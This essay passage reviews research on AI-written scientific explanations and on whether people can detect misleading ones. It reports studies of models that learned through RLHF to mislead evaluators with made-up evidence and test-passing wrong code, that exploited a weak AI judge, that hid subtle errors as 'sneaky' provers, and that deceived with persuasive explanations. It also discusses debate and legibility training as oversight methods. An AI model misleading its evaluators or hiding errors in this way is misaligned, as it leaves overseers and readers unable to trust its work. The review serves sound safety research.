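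Distill, an online journal of interactive articles about machine learning, tried to fix this by making explanations count as publications. A little over a year after its formal launch, it reported over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper (Distill, 2018). But in July 2021 it announced a one-year break that might be extended indefinitely (Distill, 2021).

The editors no longer believed that a journal would affect authors' careers. Open-minded institutions took good explanations seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones did not value them even when a journal published them. The editors, all volunteers, had spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles, and several had burned out. They also struggled to coach authors whose work they might have to reject, and critics accused them of using the journal to promote their own articles.

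They concluded that the main bottleneck was the effort each article took and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills it required. This makes AI look more promising than the 2017 essay suggests, because AI might make explanations much easier to produce, even though it can't make universities value them.

How much AI can help depends on the task. Summarizing papers deals mostly with noise, and re-explaining a paper for a particular reader makes up for poor exposition. Fixing undigested ideas and bad notation is harder, because it requires a new abstraction that simplifies a whole field.

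### Summaries that claim too much

A summary saves time only if people can rely on it without reading the paper. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested the reliability of 4,900 summaries by 10 models. They checked whether the summaries broadened a study's conclusion by dropping a restriction on who it applied to, changing "worked" to "works," or adding a recommendation.

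In one case, a trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by the AI model LLaMA 3.3 omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Most of the AI summaries had more:

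| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request | Broad conclusions when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full articles with expert summaries written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

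These figures count changes in wording, not false statements. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were justified, and doctors might reasonably accept some of them. The newest models tested are from early 2025, so the rates may be outdated. But greater ability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, because several newer models overgeneralized more than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, but did not test, that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. If they are right, overgeneralization would be a real case of the selection for pleasing explanations described earlier.

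### Surveys of whole fields

A survey article could save more time than summaries of single papers because it covers hundreds of papers. AI-written surveys still seem worse than human-written ones. *SurveyBench* (2025) found that they scored 21 percent lower on content, on average.

AI-written literature surveys can improve with revision. For *ARISE* (2025), two professors, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student rated five AI-written surveys before and after an AI system revised them. The average score rose from 70.2 to 83.7 out of 100. But the experts used the same criteria as the system's automated evaluation, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the surveys to those criteria. The experts also didn't rate any human-written surveys for comparison.

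Expert ratings may miss errors too. Three outside experts compared surveys for *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) on organization, analysis, completeness and use of the literature. They did not have to verify every technical claim, which is understandable because the surveys covered 30 topics. But a newcomer therefore can't tell from a high rating whether she would learn the field correctly from the survey, and none of these ratings involved testing a reader.

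### Re-explaining a paper

Researchers have tested readers more often with plain-language summaries of medical studies. In these tests, what people like and what they understand often differ.

In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) compared human and AI summaries of 18 reviews of medical evidence. Eleven laypeople and two of the study's co-authors rated the summaries without knowing who had written each one. They judged 64 percent of the AI summaries good enough to submit, compared with 36 percent of the human ones. They also gave the AI summaries a median of 10 out of 10 for readability and the human ones 8, but nobody tested what they had understood.

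Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested summaries of 50 papers on 150 laypeople. Readers rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as human ones, but they answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly with the human versions, which they could still see while answering. When they had to write down what they remembered without the summary, they did about equally well with both kinds. That recall score only measured how many of the summary's words people reproduced, so it is weak evidence of understanding. The evidence on GPT-4 is mixed, since Neuroscience News describes a study by Markowitz in which its summaries improved comprehension.

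Readability formulas don't settle whether AI makes research easier to understand. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-4's summaries scored as easier to read than the human ones, even though people understood GPT-4's less well. In *Not too long do read* (2025), every model's very short summaries scored as harder to read than the papers' own abstracts.

An AI system can also ask what the reader wants to know, which a printed summary can't do. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people without medical training expert-written summaries of three studies. For three other studies, the same people asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary for them. They averaged 9.83 on comprehension questions with the personal summaries and 9.03 with the experts' (95 percent confidence interval for the difference: 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people did better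 with the personal summaries and 13 did worse.

This is encouraging, but the personal summaries always came second, and the conversation gave people extra time with the material. Only 50 of the 128 people invited completed every stage. People's ratings of the summaries were also unrelated to how much they understood.

Personalization also made the models less reliable. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 information about each reader. Its summaries then answered 56 percent of readers' questions, up from 43 percent, but a search of the medical literature supported 51 percent of its added explanations, down from 64 percent. Unsupported explanations may still be true, but a layperson has little chance of knowing which ones are.

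Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, measured learning more directly by asking the same questions before and after reading, without letting people look back at the text. They first tried this with texts that people had written about 30 research topics. Thirty science and engineering undergraduates read news articles on some topics, abstracts on others and social media posts on the rest:

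| Text | Average reading time | Average score afterward |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 168 seconds | 80% |
| Abstract | 92 seconds | 75% |
| Social media post | 36 seconds | 49% |

The news articles took 83 percent longer to read than the abstracts, but the difference in learning was not statistically significant. The comparison may favor the abstracts, since the questions came from them. Still, a friendlier explanation doesn't necessarily save readers time.

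Soós and colleagues then trained a small AI model on articles that simulated readers had learned from. People preferred its articles to those of another AI system in 87 percent of comparisons. On a test from memory, they scored 88 percent after reading the small model's articles and 86 percent after reading the other system's. They learned 78 percent of what they hadn't known before from the small model's articles, compared with 72 percent from the others. The gain in learning was modest despite the strong preference. Common automatic measures of text quality barely predicted what people learned.

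These studies tested laypeople and students, mostly on facts and simple inferences. A researcher building on a paper has to understand far more of it. AI can evidently help beginners grasp the main point of a study, but that is a small part of the work Olah and Carter had in mind.

### New abstractions

Distilling an idea often means transforming it, and Olah and Carter argue that this can take as much effort and deep understanding as discovering it did. A good notation also has a larger benefit than a good summary, because it saves time on every paper that uses it rather than on just one. A reader who spends 40 hours learning a notation that saves half an hour per paper recovers that time after 80 papers.

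AI-written surveys are a natural place to look for new abstractions, since a survey has to divide up its field. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) finds little sign of them. It points to several AI-written surveys of vision transformers, a kind of neural network for images, that all divide the field into similar sections, such as network designs and applications. It suggests that a good human survey might instead group the networks by how they save computing power. This is a position paper with examples chosen to support its argument, and better models may do better. But a new way to group papers would still be a modest abstraction compared with algebra or Feynman's diagrams.

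Language models are trained on far more text from every field than any person has read, so they might be good at detecting when two fields use different names for the same idea. But, as with AI-designed notations, nobody appears to have tested whether abstractions invented by AI help people learn faster. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the hopeful view depends much more on such abstractions than on summaries.

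If people leave the search to AI, they may also lose the understanding that comes from doing it themselves. Olah and Carter note that researchers who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. A person who spends 300 hours distilling a theorem can then answer questions about it. If an AI system writes the explanation, nobody gains that understanding until somebody studies it.

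### More explanations and more papers

AI reduces the work of explaining a paper but also increases the number of papers that need explaining. The backlog shrinks only if the first effect is larger.

Imagine a field that can spend 60,000 hours a year on distillation, the full-time work of about 30 people:

| Hours to explain a paper | New papers per year | Papers explained per year | Change in backlog per year |
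|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 200 | +800 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 2,000 | +8,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 20,000 | −10,000 |

The backlog shrinks only if the field explains papers faster than it publishes them. This field starts out explaining one new paper in five, so with the same hours available, the time per explanation has to fall more than fivefold even if output stays the same. A tenfold cut would then be enough, but if output also rose tenfold, the cut would have to be more than fiftyfold.

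The human work needed to explain research includes checking the explanation. If an AI system writes one in a minute but a specialist needs 20 hours to make sure it's right, the explanation still takes at least 20 hours of human work. The evidence on overgeneralization suggests that people can't safely skip this check. Formal proofs may help in mathematics, but only if the explanation follows the argument that the computer checked.

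If explanations took less time to produce, distillation would also be worthwhile for specialized papers with few readers. In the earlier example, cutting the time for a rewrite from 300 hours to 30 would lower the break-even point from 200 readers to 20. But researchers would have to resist publishing ten explanations of the same popular paper, because choosing among them would add to the work that explanations are supposed to save readers.

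A field could also reduce the number of papers that need explaining. It could start with the results that many others depend on, as Heidari and Mohseni suggest, and leave the rest until someone needs them. This is probably the most realistic way to shrink the backlog if AI output keeps growing.

### Why clearing the backlog would help only once

Suppose distillation rewrites every paper so that a researcher spends half as long on each one, 1.5 hours instead of 3. With 300 hours a year, she can read 200 papers instead of 100. The next year she can again read 200, because each one still takes 1.5 hours, so distillation has given her only a constant-factor gain. If her field then doubles its output, she can follow the same share of it as she did before distillation.

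New abstractions could turn this into a gain in growth rate. Suppose one arrives every year, takes her 40 hours to learn and cuts the time she needs for every later paper by 10 percent. In the first year she gets through only 193 papers, because learning the abstraction takes more time than it saves. By the seventh year she gets through 362, and the number keeps rising by 11 percent a year as long as equally useful abstractions arrive.

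At that rate, the number of papers she can follow doubles about every six and a half years, while AI capabilities have been growing much faster. AI might supply abstractions faster, but learning eight a year would take her 320 hours, which is more than she has. To go much faster, she would need abstractions that each simplify more of the field or take less time to learn.

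## Can people tell a faithful explanation from a misleading one?

AI-written explanations save readers time only if readers can tell which ones to trust. Most people judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, but psychologists have found that this feeling of understanding is unreliable even for simple objects such as zippers.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Participants saw examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their own on a seven-point scale. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account before rating themselves again. In several versions of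 the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who zips up a coat every day has good evidence that she knows how to use a zipper, but she may never have tested whether she knows how its parts make it work.

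Other researchers have found the illusion repeatedly. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested for it in 48 children in each of three school grades, starting with kindergarten. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. According to *Too humble for words*, researchers have also extended the procedure to political policies. Part of the illusion may be a statistical effect, because people who rate themselves unusually high once tend to rate themselves closer to the average the next time. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that researchers disagree about how large this part is. The statistical effect wouldn't easily explain why the illusion is bigger for mechanisms than for facts.

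Trying to explain something is an easy way to discover that you don't understand it, but it can't show you that the explanation you learned was wrong.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

People can end up with a false explanation because an AI system made a mistake, because someone used it to deceive them, or because it argued for one side whether or not that side was right. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they could also be better at deceiving and persuading people.

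Even unintentional mistakes can become harder to spot if training rewards a model for approval. Companies commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers like those that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared models before and after this training on two tasks. In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and saw a model's argument for one of the answers. In the other, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write tests.

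| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot users' general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the programs written after training, so they weren't getting lazy.

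Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, so readers could tell something was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator thought to write, even when they failed most of the full set of tests.

Wen and colleagues did not instruct the models to mislead anyone. When they rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models' mistakes fooled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. This experiment supports the earlier worry that selecting explanations for approval favors misleading ones. The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had only minutes, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well experts would judge the output of current systems.

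Researchers later found a similar problem with AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained models to argue about math before a weaker AI judge. Accuracy improved, but the models also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Explanations designed to deceive

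In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 people to rate the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5, then showed them an AI verdict and let them revise their ratings. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

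A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and an explanation added another 0.3. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and did so more when they came with an explanation. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. People who said they knew a lot about the topic were more likely than others to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

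Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is weaker, because people who already recognize a headline as true can raise their rating only slightly when an honest explanation agrees with them.

People did resist bad logic, believing false headlines about 0.35 points less when the explanation, even if true, would not have established the verdict. Readers can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing the topic, but they need outside knowledge to check the premises themselves. Checking the logic will probably protect readers less as models improve, because a better model can argue validly from one false premise to a false conclusion.

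One of the study's published examples shows how hard it is to check explanations. It labels the statement that an airplane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This may be only a slip in an illustration, and the main results concern headlines, but the researchers had checked every explanation independently, with instructions from a professional fact-checker.

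### Whether explanations make people rely on wrong advice

An explanation could help people notice bad advice by giving them something to check, or it could make bad advice more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. When explanations contradicted themselves, people relied on wrong answers less than they did with no explanation.

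Danry and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which explanations did reduce overreliance. The two studies' results are compatible if explanations help when they make an answer easier to check and do harm when they only make it sound better. A reader can check an answer by comparing it with a source outside the AI system or by finding a contradiction in the explanation.

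Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people could tell a truthful AI adviser from a misleading one to some extent. They assigned GPT-4o to argue that a claim about COVID-19 was true or false, regardless of which was right, and let people question it for three rounds. When people started out wrong and the AI argued for the truth, people changed their minds in 75 percent of sessions. When they started out right and the AI argued for the falsehood, they changed their minds in 51 percent, which left them right only about half the time.

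### Out-persuading expert humans

AI systems can also change people's minds when the aim is neither to teach nor to deceive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to change their minds. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

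On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did. It also beat the top performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them and practicing against it. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and AI still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

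AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). Factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take 74 minutes, but a typical conversation lasted 14.

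People rarely noticed when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (correlation of 0.05). People were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers chatting with strangers about questions that have no agreed answer. A mathematician reading a proof can stop and check a line. She is more likely to be misled if she has hundreds of manuscripts to get through, because she then has little time to check each one, like someone faced with 37 claims in 14 minutes.

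### Training models to write for weaker checkers

Researchers have tried to make mistakes easier to find by changing how models write. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school math problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions became more accurate but much harder to read, and people who had 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them.

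The researchers then added a small model, the verifier, and trained it to judge solutions. They rewarded the larger model when the verifier accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. They trained the verifier on both kinds and repeated the cycle. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training didn't use their judgments. The method therefore seems to make honest mistakes easier to see.

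The training also produced a model that was better at hiding errors. Its later sneaky solutions contained subtler errors, such as a mistranslated phrase in an otherwise sound calculation. People caught fewer of these errors, but that finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

Readable solutions were also less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, about 60 percent were correct instead of 80. They avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution for a verifier. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the originals and 22.3 percent for their own version of the older method. They did not test whether people found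 the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a rewrite faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the original, so a rewrite could give a completely different reason for the answer and still count as faithful. Kirchner and colleagues say that their method lets people check whether a solution is correct but does not address how the model found it. Neither method would detect a good argument that hides the model's real reasons.

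The verifier also can't be too much weaker than the model it checks. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Different settings might fix this, and a result about small language models may not apply to people. But if something similar is true of people, this remedy will stop working at some point as models improve.

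### A second AI that argues back

A reader who can't find the flaw in an explanation might still recognize it when someone points it out. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both compared this with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer:

| Study | Help from AI | Correct before | Correct after |
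|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, claims about COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, new technologies | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate clearly helped more in both studies, but it didn't make people reliable. Carro and colleagues gave people two options and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from below chance (50 percent) to 57.6 percent. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3 percent.

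Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance. We therefore can't assume that a weaker AI model could judge in place of people.

Debate catches errors that an opponent can find and explain in a few sentences. It is likely to miss errors that the debaters share, and in both studies they were copies of the same model. It can also fail when an argument is so complicated that the opponent knows it is wrong but can't show where. In these experiments, one debater was always defending the right answer, whereas two AI explanations of a new theorem could both be wrong.

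Training might make debate more useful. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2026) found the first evidence that training models through debate makes them less likely to exploit flaws in their rewards than a standard method does. But Wells and colleagues saw debaters learn to exploit their judge, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger with very capable models.

### Predicting new cases without help

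The remedies so far mostly test whether an answer is right. To test the explanation itself, we can ask a reader to predict something it doesn't mention.

Dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Suppose an AI system explains that this is because corner squares are hard to cover, which sounds reasonable but is false. The reader is then asked about a board missing two corners on the same side. The false explanation suggests that dominoes can't cover this board either, but they can, with three dominoes in the shortened row and four in each of the other seven. A reader who had learned the real explanation would know that these two corners have different colors, so removing them leaves equal numbers of black and white squares, unlike removing opposite corners.

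Researchers use the same idea to test explanations of AI models. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people read a model's explanation of one answer and infer its answers to other questions. A good explanation has to be precise, so that these predictions are right, and general, so that it covers many new cases. "I admitted this patient because she is patient 17" could be perfectly precise, but it isn't general, because a doctor can't learn anything from it about other patients.

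People can often guess a model's answers without an explanation, so newer tests measure how much an explanation improves their guesses. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, then guesses the model's answer to the new question, first without the explanation and then with it. If a doctor predicts 70 of 100 decisions correctly without the explanation and 71 with it, she has learned almost nothing from it, even if she liked it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a test of this kind with both people and AI judges.

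*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly tests whether a weaker model can finish a stronger model's reasoning after being given the first part. The same test would suit a mathematician, who could read half of an AI-written proof and try to complete it.

Testing readers' predictions about new cases exposes empty explanations, false ones that lead to wrong predictions, and readers who only think they understand. It misses errors in cases nobody tries. The hospital rule that wrongly sent 50 patients home would pass a test that included none of them, and a deceptive system that chose the test cases could leave those patients out. Somebody also has to find out what really happens in each new case, which takes seconds for a chatbot's answer but could take years for a drug.

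### Formal checking

A proof checker such as Lean catches any gap in a formal proof, whether it comes from a mistake or a deliberate trick, and isn't affected by fatigue or confident writing. But it checks only the formal proof, and as the Navier–Stokes case showed, the readable paper may contain a different argument. A computer could verify the domino theorem without detecting that the explanation about corners is false.

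A computer could check an explanation if somebody turned it into a precise claim, such as "no board that is missing two corners can be covered with dominoes." It would quickly find a counterexample to that claim. Formal checking and prediction therefore work well together in mathematics, where a person can say what an explanation implies and a computer can test it. Most claims in biology or politics can't be put in a form that a proof checker could settle.

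### Whether checking keeps up with persuasion

As explanations improve, people may get better at checking them, or the explanations may become convincing faster than people learn to check them. When people have no help, the evidence favors the second possibility, since approval training, deceptive explanations and volume all made false claims easier to accept. Results from legibility training and debate support the first, but the human tests used school math and simple choices between two options.

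Researchers could test this by having successive AI models explain results that specialists already understand. Some explanations would be faithful, and others would contain the model's own mistakes, deliberate deception or one-sided advocacy. Some of the misleading ones should give a false reason for a true result, a case most existing experiments leave out. Students who don't yet know the subject would stand in for experts facing results that nobody understands yet. They would judge the explanations in a fixed time, with and without each remedy, and make predictions about new cases.

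The most useful number would be the difference between the share of faithful explanations that people accept and the share of misleading ones. Here is what it might look like for two models, with invented figures:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations that people accept | 70% | 90% |
| Misleading explanations that people accept | 40% | 80% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 30 | 10 |
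| Share of all explanations that are misleading | 30% | 5% |
| Share that are misleading and accepted | 12% | 4% |

In this example, the difference shrinks from 30 points to 10 from one model to the next, so people have become much worse at telling the two kinds of explanation apart. A growing difference would show that checking was keeping up. People still accept fewer false explanations overall, because the newer model makes fewer mistakes. If all the errors are unintentional, relying on the newer model is worthwhile. But if the model or someone controlling it is deceiving people, the low average error rate offers little protection, because the misleading explanations can be saved for the most important questions, and people would accept four out of five of them.
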